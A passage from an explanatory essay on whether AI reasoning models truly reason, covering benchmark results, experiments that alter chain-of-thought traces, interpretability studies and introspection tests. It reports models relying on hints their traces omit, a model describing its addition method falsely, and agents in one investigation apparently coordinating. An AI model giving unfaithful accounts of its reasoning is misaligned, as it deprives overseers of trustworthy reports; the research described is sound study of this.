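While researchers argued about the Tower of Hanoi and river-crossing puzzles, reasoning models were becoming very good at mathematics. In 2025 they achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao also used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems in several branches of mathematics.

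FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how fast the scores rose. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. It then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The sets differ, but the corrections can hardly account for most of the rise.

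An OpenAI model's proof on the unit distance problem went beyond any set of prepared test questions. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, the model solved it in one shot. OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning trace, so outsiders can judge the proof much better than how the model reached it.

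These successes are compatible with the failures on puzzles. A proof may need one excellent idea and a few pages of careful argument, while a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi needs 4,095 simple moves in the right order. Someone can be good at finding proofs but bad at carrying out thousands of moves without a mistake. A single proof also shows that a model can succeed, whereas a puzzle score measures how often it does.

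Kambhampati calls the limit on how many steps a model can follow its "inference horizon". He thinks Apple's researchers exposed this limit and newer models have extended it, though unevenly. He suspects most of them have still not learned the underlying algorithms. The mathematical results do not rule out his point about long procedures. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory obtained results similar to Apple's, wants systems to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning. For someone who needs 4,095 correct moves, knowing whether a system can do this is probably more useful than deciding whether it reasons.

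### Right answers on other grounds

A model can also get the right answer by using a rule that its examiners never intended. In a visual puzzle, for instance, the solver might study a few examples to work out which shape to keep. If the largest shape happens to be red in every example, "keep the red one" works as well as "keep the largest". The two rules give different answers only when the largest shape is not red.

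Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute studied reasoning models on analogy-like visual puzzles. According to Quanta Magazine, the models could do extremely well on a carefully designed set of puzzles while relying on "surface-level 'shortcuts'". Their accuracy alone would have suggested that they had grasped the intended ideas. Shortcuts matter even if reasoning is defined by performance, because a shortcut stops working on problems where it and the intended rule give different answers.

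A study of news credibility raises a similar concern outside mathematics and puzzles. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi describes how he and his fellow researchers asked 50 people and six language models to rate news sources for credibility and explain their ratings. The models often reached conclusions similar to people's. But people referred to facts, earlier events and their own experience, while the models' explanations reflected patterns in language, such as which words tend to occur together.

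Quattrociocchi concludes that the models match people's answers for reasons unlike human reasoning. The explanations are weaker evidence for this than he suggests, because a model's written reasons may not be what produced its rating. People's reasons can also be unreliable, and many people judge a newspaper mainly by its reputation. A better test would separate style from accuracy, for example with a careful report written in the style of a tabloid, or a false one in the style of a respected newspaper. If the models judged by style and the people by the facts, their ratings would differ.

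### What a score can establish

Test scores are appropriate evidence of reasoning in the performance sense if the problems are new, vary in wording and length, and distinguish the intended rule from likely shortcuts. By that standard, the best reasoning models of 2026 reason about many mathematical problems. The evidence that they reason through very long procedures without tools is much weaker, and a high score on one kind of problem doesn't show much about performance on another.

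Even a perfect score would not show that a model reasons in the process sense. Utsho and colleagues define reasoning as producing a sequence of legal, consistent steps from the starting position to the goal. This definition seems to describe a process, but their program checks only the list of moves in the model's answer. It would accept a correct list whether the model worked out each move from the position before it or recalled the whole list. Random labels and larger towers make recall less likely, but they don't show which other method the model used, or whether the steps in its trace had anything to do with that method. A low score doesn't rule out reasoning in this sense either, because a model that derives each move from the previous one can still make a mistake at move 100.

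## Experiments that alter the text written before the answer

To find out whether a model used the working above its answer, researchers can change the working and see whether the answer changes too.

Three claims about traces are easy to confuse. Suppose a model writes "the discount comes off the original price, so 20 / 0.8 = 25" and answers $25. The trace helps if the model gets more such questions right when it writes a trace. Its content matters if a different text of the same length would have helped less. It describes the cause if the model answered $25 because of that division, and not because, for example, the user had mentioned $25 earlier. Almost nobody disputes that traces help on many tasks, but this doesn't show that their content matters or that they describe the cause.

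### Mazes with another maze's working

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models on mazes because a program can check every line of the trace. Each maze is a 30 by 30 grid, and the model has to write a path from a start cell to a goal cell. The traces come from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet examined. Each cell's score is its number of steps from the start plus its horizontal and vertical distance from the goal. For example, a cell that is seven steps from the start, and two columns and three rows from the goal, scores 7 + 2 + 3 = 12. A* examines the listed cell with the lowest score, adds its neighbours to the list, and repeats this until it examines the goal.

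The researchers trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. Some networks saw only the paths, while others saw the correct A* trace before each path. For a further set of networks, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes, so that a search of the wrong maze came before the right path. These are the results for networks trained on mazes without loops:

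| Text before the path in training | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Valid traces among those | Correct paths, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| Correct trace | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Another maze's trace | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |

The network trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet it did slightly better than the network trained on correct traces. The gap was larger on mazes with randomly placed walls, where the network trained on swapped traces scored 89.1% and the one trained on correct traces scored 56.2%. The traces helped these networks, but not by describing a search of the right maze.

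In a smaller training set, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of them swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters, but it recovered when they swapped them all. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. Perhaps a network that sees both relevant and irrelevant traces cannot learn either to rely on them or to ignore them.

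They also rewarded the networks for correct paths, much as developers train reasoning models. On randomly walled mazes, the accuracy of the network trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On loop-free mazes, validity hardly changed. Rewarding correct answers can therefore make traces less valid, though it does not always do so.

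The 10% score without traces may exaggerate how useful irrelevant traces are. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) reports that a network of 8 million parameters, trained to predict several steps at once, solved 85.5% of similar mazes without traces. A network almost twice as large, trained to predict only the next token, solved 13.3%. The mazes were therefore hard to learn through ordinary next-token training, and irrelevant traces may somehow have made that learning easier.

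The advantage also disappeared in a larger model already trained on ordinary text. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on loop-free mazes, it solved 99.7% of them without traces, 98.0% with swapped traces and 100% with correct ones. On mazes with long corridors, the figures were 78.2%, 76.6% and 99.3%, so only the correct traces helped. But on cave-like mazes, the model trained without traces did best.

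### Wrong facts before right answers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tried a similar experiment with questions in ordinary language. One question lists a man's jobs and asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University. A correct trace names the type of question and quotes the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. A wrong trace names the wrong type and quotes an irrelevant job, but the answer given after it is still the museum.

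The researchers trained models with correct traces, wrong traces or none, and then measured how many new questions each model answered correctly:

| Questions | Model | No trace | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping dates | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Overlapping dates | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Overlapping dates | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
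| Web searches | Qwen3 1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Web searches | Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Simple reading puzzles | Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Simple reading puzzles | Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Models trained on wrong traces sometimes did better than those trained on correct ones, as Bhambri and colleagues emphasise, but more often they did worse. Only Qwen3 on web searches gained much from either kind of trace. Where traces don't help, the experiment can't show what makes them helpful. The models also didn't always write the kind of trace they were trained on. On the questions about dates, the two smaller models trained on wrong traces still picked out the relevant fact 57% and 74% of the time.

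*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training a model on a stronger model's traces can improve its reasoning even when the traces end in wrong answers, and can work better than training on human-written solutions. This is less surprising than the maze result, since a trace with one error can still contain many correct steps. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did best when trained only on traces that had led to right answers.

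### School problems that need correct working

The best evidence that content matters comes from Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Kambhampati. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, they trained networks of 124 million parameters on artificial school problems. A problem might give the number of manatees in each marsh and the number of organs in each manatee, and the network must work out how many organs are in each marsh. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so the count returns to 0 after 22. A program can check the whole trace because the quantities required at every step are known.

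The networks learned from problems with up to 15 operations, and the researchers tested them on problems with up to 23:

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
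| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Always answering 0 would score about 15%. On the hard problems, networks trained on another problem's traces did little better than that, and no better than networks without traces.

A difference between the tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with the maze experiment. A path through a maze is a long answer, so a network can do much of the computation while writing it. The answer to a school problem is one number, so the trace is the only place the network can write its intermediate results.

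Puduppully and colleagues also conclude from the scrambled traces that a trace can be useful without being valid. Scrambling the first 10% of sentences did not lower accuracy, although no trace passed the check afterwards. But the rest of the working was intact, and the first sentence of such a trace can only copy a number that the problem already states. Losing more of the working did lower accuracy.

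Training on correct traces didn't guarantee correct working either. When the network trained this way answered correctly, its trace was invalid 0.5% of the time on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% of the time on problems with 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had correct arithmetic but used a wrong quantity somewhere. Some of these right answers were probably luck, since multiplying by zero hides earlier mistakes. Even so, neat working above a right answer is weaker evidence of a sound derivation when the problem is longer than those in training.

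Earlier researchers had taken these networks' short solutions as a sign of planning, because the networks calculated only what the question needed. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by asking about a different quantity without changing the rest of the problem. At 20 operations, the share of correct answers that included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, or from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant facts. Most of the extra steps led towards the quantity the original question asked for. This suggests that habit played some part, but over 90% of the correct answers still had no unnecessary steps, so the networks usually adapted to the new question.

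### Dots in place of words

If a trace helps only by giving the network more runs before it answers, meaningless tokens might work just as well. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested this by replacing traces with rows of dots of different lengths, up to the length of the longest of 100 traces for the same question. The dots didn't improve the commercial models' answers.

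The following year, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that on certain tasks, models can do as well by writing dots before the answer as by writing out their reasoning. Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can therefore do useful work that their visible text doesn't reveal. The paper didn't show that ordinary models do this without special training.

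More recent evidence suggests that some large models benefit from dots without being trained to use them. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested large models without this training on tasks such as solving systems of equations. Dots improved their accuracy, and longer rows helped more up to a point, after which the benefit levelled off and then declined. The 2023 result therefore no longer holds for all large models. Words may still help in ways that dots don't, and for some problems there is a mathematical reason to expect this.

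### What writing a result makes possible

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one below, so a single run can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence. Writing a token lets the network add a result to its input, where the next run can use it from the first layer onward.

Suppose a ball is under the second of five cups, and someone swaps cups 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 4, then 4 and 3. The ball's position after each swap is 1, 1, 4 and 3. A model that writes down these positions can work out each new one from just the last position and the next swap, which takes the same small amount of work however many swaps there are. A suitable network of fixed depth can therefore follow n swaps by writing n positions.

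Without a written trace, the network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would take 10 rounds, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a million would take 20. Since the number of rounds grows with the list, a long enough list would need more rounds than a fixed number of layers can perform.

Computer scientists have good reason to doubt that a cleverer method could avoid this. A transformer that answers at once and stores its numbers with limited precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their gates can count inputs. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that allows circuits to get deeper, though only slowly, as the input gets longer. A fixed-depth method for the cups would therefore provide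 one for every problem in NC¹. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* explains that dots don't remove this limit. They let the network do more work in parallel, but every dot is the same whatever the network has calculated, so it can't write "4" as a dot and then read it back at the first layer.

The argument concerns what a network with the right parameters could do on lists of any length. It doesn't show that training finds those parameters. A network with 60 layers might also track a thousand swaps without writing a trace, by using the pairing method. Still, the argument refutes the general claim that a trace's content can't matter. If someone changed the third written position from 4 to 5, a model following the procedure would finish at cup 5 instead of cup 3. Such a model would be reasoning in the process sense, since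 each written position would support the next.

### Which steps change the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested whether reasoning models' answers depend on the individual steps written before them. They slightly changed the numbers in one step of a reasoning trace, cut the trace off there, and asked for the final result. They compared the probability of the model's original answer with and without the change. They repeated the test after altering all the earlier steps, in case a step mattered only when the earlier ones couldn't make up for it.

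A step's "True-Thinking Score" is the average size of the two effects. Suppose changing the division in the shirt trace lowers the probability of "$25" from 96% to 90%, and the same change lowers it from 70% to 20% when the earlier steps are also altered. The score is (0.06 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.28. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that changing it moves the probability by an average of half a percentage point or less.

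On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative by this standard, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. A few steps had large effects. In a smaller model on another set of problems, 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. Removing Nemotron's highest-scoring steps quickly lowered its accuracy, while removing the lowest-scoring half made little difference. Much of a trace may therefore be unnecessary even if the answer depends heavily on the rest.

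The test probably underrates steps that prepare for later work. Because the model must answer immediately, a step that introduces a useful method appears to matter little if the model still has calculations to do. The removal experiment has a similar weakness, since the remaining steps may already contain the answer or something close to it.

A further experiment avoids this problem. Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 traces from which they had removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps. The model then wrote its own traces for new problems. Its accuracy on the mathematics set stayed at 88% while the average trace fell from 732 tokens to 488, so some of the text it used to write was evidently unnecessary for that accuracy.

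### Causes that the trace leaves out

A trace can affect the answer and still be misleading about where the answer came from. Researchers test this by adding a hint to the prompt. For example, they might ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its trace mentions the professor.

According to Zhao and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models can rely on such hints without acknowledging them. The trace may instead give what looks like an independent argument for B. The hint may have led the model to write that argument, which may then have made the model more likely to answer B. In that case, the content of the trace affected the answer, but the trace left out the original cause.

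Models can change their answers without a hint, so a trace that omits the hint isn't always unfaithful. If a model chooses B 10% of the time without the hint and 60% of the time with it, about one in six of its B answers might have occurred anyway, and in those cases the trace would not be unfaithful for leaving out the professor. Mentioning the hint doesn't prove faithfulness either, since a model could write that it considered the professor's view and decided independently when it had just adopted that view. Hint tests are therefore better at detecting unfaithful traces than at confirming faithful ones.

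### Length as a measure of effort

A longer trace involves more computation, but the extra computation may not be useful. Some researchers nonetheless treat a long trace as a sign that the model is thinking hard.

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), de Varda and colleagues compared the length of models' traces with the cost of thinking for people. In 2026, Vankov and colleagues replied with a paper whose title objected to "correlations without causation", and Hu replied by asking whether the traces reflect cognitive cost or "performative scaffolding". Their caution seems reasonable, because a person takes longer to add ten numbers than three, and a model will probably write more for ten too, even if the two add in entirely different ways.

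Valmeekam and colleagues compared the length of their networks' traces with the length of the correct A* search. The rank correlation was 0.98 on mazes like those in training and 0.02 on randomly walled mazes. They also gave a network 100 grids with no maze, where A* needs very little search. The network solved five, and it often wrote more than 32,000 tokens without reaching an answer.

Trace length therefore doesn't reliably measure how hard a problem is. It might still reflect how hard the problem is for a particular model, since people also struggle with easy problems that are unfamiliar. A better test is whether removing the trace lowers accuracy more on harder problems. It did in the experiment by Puduppully and colleagues, where accuracy without traces averaged 87.6% over the whole training range but only 24.7% at its hardest level.

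Training can also lengthen traces for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the problem. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's method divides the reward for an answer equally among the tokens. When an answer is wrong, a longer trace means a smaller penalty per token, so training can favour longer traces. The researchers therefore reject DeepSeek's view that the increasing length of its model's traces showed that the model was learning to think.

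### Traces as learned additions to the prompt

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest another way to understand why traces help, though they call it speculative. For a task T, there may be some extra text A that makes a correct solution more likely:

P(correct solution | T + A) > P(correct solution | T)

People already add such text by hand when they write "Let's think step by step". Under this proposal, a reasoning model has learned to write its own suitable addition for each task. The addition only has to work for the model, so people needn't understand it. Kambhampati and colleagues cite apparently meaningless strings that can make models ignore their safety training, and experiments in which models use intermediate vectors that don't correspond to any word. They also say DeepSeek's model became less accurate when the company retrained it to write more readable traces.

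The proposal explains how irrelevant text could help, but it is compatible with the view that content matters. A list of the ball's positions is also an addition to the prompt that makes the right answer more likely, and it does so because the positions are correct. Explaining why a trace helps therefore requires explaining why some additions work better than others. For long lists of swaps, part of the reason is that the better additions contain the results the next step needs.

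### From small models to leading ones

Most of these training experiments used networks far smaller than the leading reasoning models, often trained from scratch on a single kind of problem. Puduppully and colleagues say that their results don't justify direct conclusions about leading systems. The exact percentages are unlikely to apply to those systems, and even the benefit of swapped traces can disappear, as it did in the 8-billion-parameter maze model.

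Training that rewards only the final answer doesn't require a model of any size to write valid or faithful reasoning. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University who also works for Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful traces. This is an informed opinion, not a measurement, and larger models might write better traces for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues, whose tests included open models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters, found that larger models generally had fewer decorative steps.

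Leading companies rarely let outsiders see raw traces. Puduppully and colleagues discuss one exception, a 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The investigators read the agents' traces and reported signs of coordination, including a trace in which an agent considered sacrificing its own success for the group. But researchers can't tell from reading a trace whether the agent would have acted differently if the text had been different. To find out, they would have to change the text and run the model again, as they can with open models.

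## Measurements of what happens inside the model

Altering a reasoning trace shows whether the answer depends on what the model wrote, but not what the network did between tokens. Researchers who have a copy of a model can record every number the network computes, but it is hard to find out what those numbers represent.

### Finding features and changing them

For every token, each layer of the network updates a long list of numbers, called a vector. Most of the network's units, or neurons, respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts rather than to a single one, such as Texas or rabbits.

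To get around this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a more readable stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The stand-in replaces the neurons with 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at once. The researchers labelled each feature by reading the passages that activated it. For example, they labelled a feature "Texas" if it was active in passages about Texas.

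They then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the next token. They discarded weak connections and grouped related features to produce a diagram of the steps from the prompt to the answer. The diagram describes the stand-in, which only approximates the original, as the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* explains. To test the diagram, they weakened or strengthened a group of features in Claude itself and checked whether the output changed as they had predicted from the diagram.

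### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first working out that the state is Texas, or by repeating a link between Dallas and Austin from its training text. The diagram showed both a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened too, and the model output other state capitals. They then suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. The model output "Sacramento", although Dallas was still in the prompt.

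This is good evidence of reasoning in the process sense. The model never wrote "Texas", but its internal representation of Texas acted as a premise. Replacing that representation with one for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, which could not have happened if the model had relied on a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

Kambhampati could reply that both steps are retrieval, since the model must have learned where Dallas is and what the capital of Texas is. That is true, but a person answering the question recalls the same two facts and reasons by combining them. The swap also suggests that the second step is fairly general, because that step worked for California as well as Texas. But the researchers had to make a stronger change to get the new answer for places that are not American states.

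Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Google DeepMind, describe the same two steps in Gemma 2 2B, an open model much smaller than Claude. The shortcut is again present alongside them.

It is much less clear how often models work this way. Lindsey and Gurnee's group got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Even a successful diagram explains only part of what happened. It includes "error nodes" for activity that the stand-in fails to reproduce, and it doesn't explain how the model moves information between tokens. It also covers only one prompt, so it can show how the model reached Austin but not how the model answers such questions in general.

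### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Although Claude 3.5 Haiku produces one token at a time, it can represent possible rhymes for a line of verse before it starts writing the line. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break.

Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break made the model write a different line, ending in "habit". Similar changes at any other token did not affect the rhyme. In a random sample of 25 other poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. It usually led up to the word sensibly, as when a line about moonlight became one about "the path of a lone white rabbit".

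This is planning in a modest sense, because a representation of a later word influences the words before it. It also illustrates Keller and Eisenmann's point that a simple training objective need not produce simple processing. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they studied. The stand-in may have failed to capture them in the other poems, or the model may sometimes write without planning ahead.

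### Adding 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it appears to run two calculations in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, which is correct.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But the diagram for the model's answer showed the same two calculations as before.

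The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Such training does not ensure that the explanation matches the method. The chatbot's claim to have been thinking of an orange was a similar mistake. In another example, the network worked backwards from a target answer to an intermediate figure that would lead to it, so a trace can also misrepresent the order of the steps.

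The false explanation is a good reason not to trust a model's account of how it reached an answer, but it doesn't show that the model had no method. It also doesn't discredit written working in general, because the model explained its one-word answer only after giving it. If it had written out the carrying first, the answer might have depended on that working.

The model also used part of this method outside the sum 36 + 59, which suggests that it had not merely memorised the answer. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in citations of scientific journals. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering implied a starting point of 1959. It predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed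 to 1998.

The details of the method are less certain. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite other researchers' evidence that networks arrange numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. A stand-in model can break such a shape into many separate features, which then look like entries in an addition table. But neither account involves carrying a 1, so the model's explanation would be wrong either way.

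### Words the model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a different method, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their "Jacobian lens" lists the words that an internal state tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ they computed:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the vector for token t at layer ℓ, and h(final, t′) is the last layer's vector for the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first vector would change the second. Averaging over 1,000 texts removes effects specific to one context. The researchers multiply an internal vector by J(ℓ) and apply the model's usual final step to score every token in the vocabulary.

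For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens assigns each word its own direction in the space of the model's internal states. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

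The direction for "spider" may already contain some of the direction for "8", in which case swapping the animals would also have unintentionally swapped the answers. The researchers tested this by swapping the answers directly. The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network than the number swap, which suggests that the model used the animal to find the number.

For one of the multi-step calculations, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. A single run of the network can therefore carry out a short chain of steps.

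These experiments strengthen the case from the Dallas example because they measure a success rate over a whole set of questions. The failed swaps are harder to interpret. They were most common when the lens had barely detected the original concept. The model may have reached those answers another way, or the lens may have missed the concept, since it can detect only concepts with single-token names.

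Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to produce. The heaviest version of this intervention lowered accuracy on the two-step questions to nearly zero, but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice tests or judgments of whether a text was positive or negative. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, probably because the written results remained available after the researchers had removed the internal ones. This fits the evidence that the content of a trace can matter.

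### What the global workspace claim covers

Global workspace theory holds that many specialised processes in the human brain run in parallel outside awareness, while a small amount of information enters a shared "workspace" that all of them can use. People can report this information, hold it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the states they identify with their lens play a similar role in language models, although these states account for at most 10% of the variation in the network's activity.

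In one test, they gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read the question:

| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
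| Say whether the passage switches language, after the researchers insert a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The model still had the information it needed to write Spanish, but it used the altered state to answer questions about the language. It seems to keep at least two versions of the same information, only one of which is available for reports and flexible use. This could explain how a model can do something well but describe it wrongly.

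The shared use of information was inconsistent. In a broader test, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another and asked different questions about it, such as a country's capital or main language. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the strength of the swap was doubled. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model has the brain's architecture. The model has no obviously separate processors for different kinds of input, and information passes through its layers only once per token, whereas the brain's workspace is thought to depend on signals that circulate. They also take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, likewise says that the result neither demonstrates subjective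 experience nor rules it out. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, note that the Anthropic report was still changing, partly in response to their questions, while they prepared their commentary.

The swaps are more relevant to the question of reasoning than the comparison with the brain is. They still do not establish how the model connects the items in a list such as "spider, legs, eight". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of inference requires states whose parts combine like words in a sentence. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may have such structure, but their lens cannot show it.

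It is also unclear whether the words in the lens should be read as thoughts. When the researchers told the model to copy a sentence without thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, that concept usually appeared in the lens anyway. The word "damn" also appeared, in 82% of trials with the assistant and 30% with its base model, but never when they told the model to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model monitoring its own thinking. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that the failure to avoid the concept caused the word, which might be a response to the instruction alone.

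McDermott's advice to replace suggestive names with neutral ones is useful here. If the researchers had called the "Texas" features G0034, replacing those features would still have changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. The "Texas" label is only approximate, since one of the features responds particularly to Texan law and government. The case for self-monitoring depends much more on what "damn" means to a human reader.

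### Detecting an injected concept

The addition example shows that a model can be wrong about its own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether models can ever be right about them by altering the models' internal activity and asking whether they noticed anything.

To inject the concept of capital letters, for instance, Lindsey recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activity on text in capitals and subtracted its activity on a control text. He then told the model in a prompt that someone might inject a "thought", and added the difference to its activity. Before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, the model reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

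Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the commercial models tested reported an injected thought. Their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, but a "yes" is good evidence of an injection. A "no" is weak evidence against one, because if half of all trials had an injection and the model detected 20% of them without false alarms, 44% of its "no" answers would be wrong.

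For Lindsey, a correct answer counts as introspection only if it depends on the internal state it reports and the model didn't infer that state from its own text. The model must also represent that it is in that state, not merely be inclined to say the related word. He concedes that his experiments don't directly demonstrate this last condition. The model may also have invented details, such as its remark that the injected thought was "overly intense".

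In another experiment, Lindsey put the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply and asked whether the model had intended it. The model called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that point, it accepted the word as intentional, so its claim depended on an earlier internal state as well as on the text. But the experiment also shows that someone with access to the network can easily make the model claim an intention it never formed.

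Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the detection result in large open models, but the models could often tell that something unusual had happened without being able to identify the concept. They tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Detecting that something is unusual is a form of self-monitoring, but it falls far short of knowing the content of one's own thoughts.

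Gurnee and colleagues had more success getting the model to name injected concepts. When they started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely guess was "elephant". Injecting the lens direction for "lightning" made it say "lightning" instead. The model named the injected concept in most trials. These directions may be easier to name because the researchers selected them for their tendency to produce particular words.

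Training also affects how well models detect injected concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms, with the best results when the model answers as its trained assistant character. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to report injected concepts, including "volcano", which was not used in its training.

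Developers may therefore be able to make models better at reporting some of their internal states. Those models might still describe their methods inaccurately, because noticing an injected concept such as "volcano" is a different task from knowing how they add 36 and 59. A more direct test would change how the model does the addition and check whether its explanation changes too.

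## Experiments in which models are asked to criticise their own answers

A model that can report an injected concept may still miss a mistake in its own arithmetic. Researchers test self-criticism more directly by showing a model an answer it has just written, asking it to look for errors, and letting it answer again.

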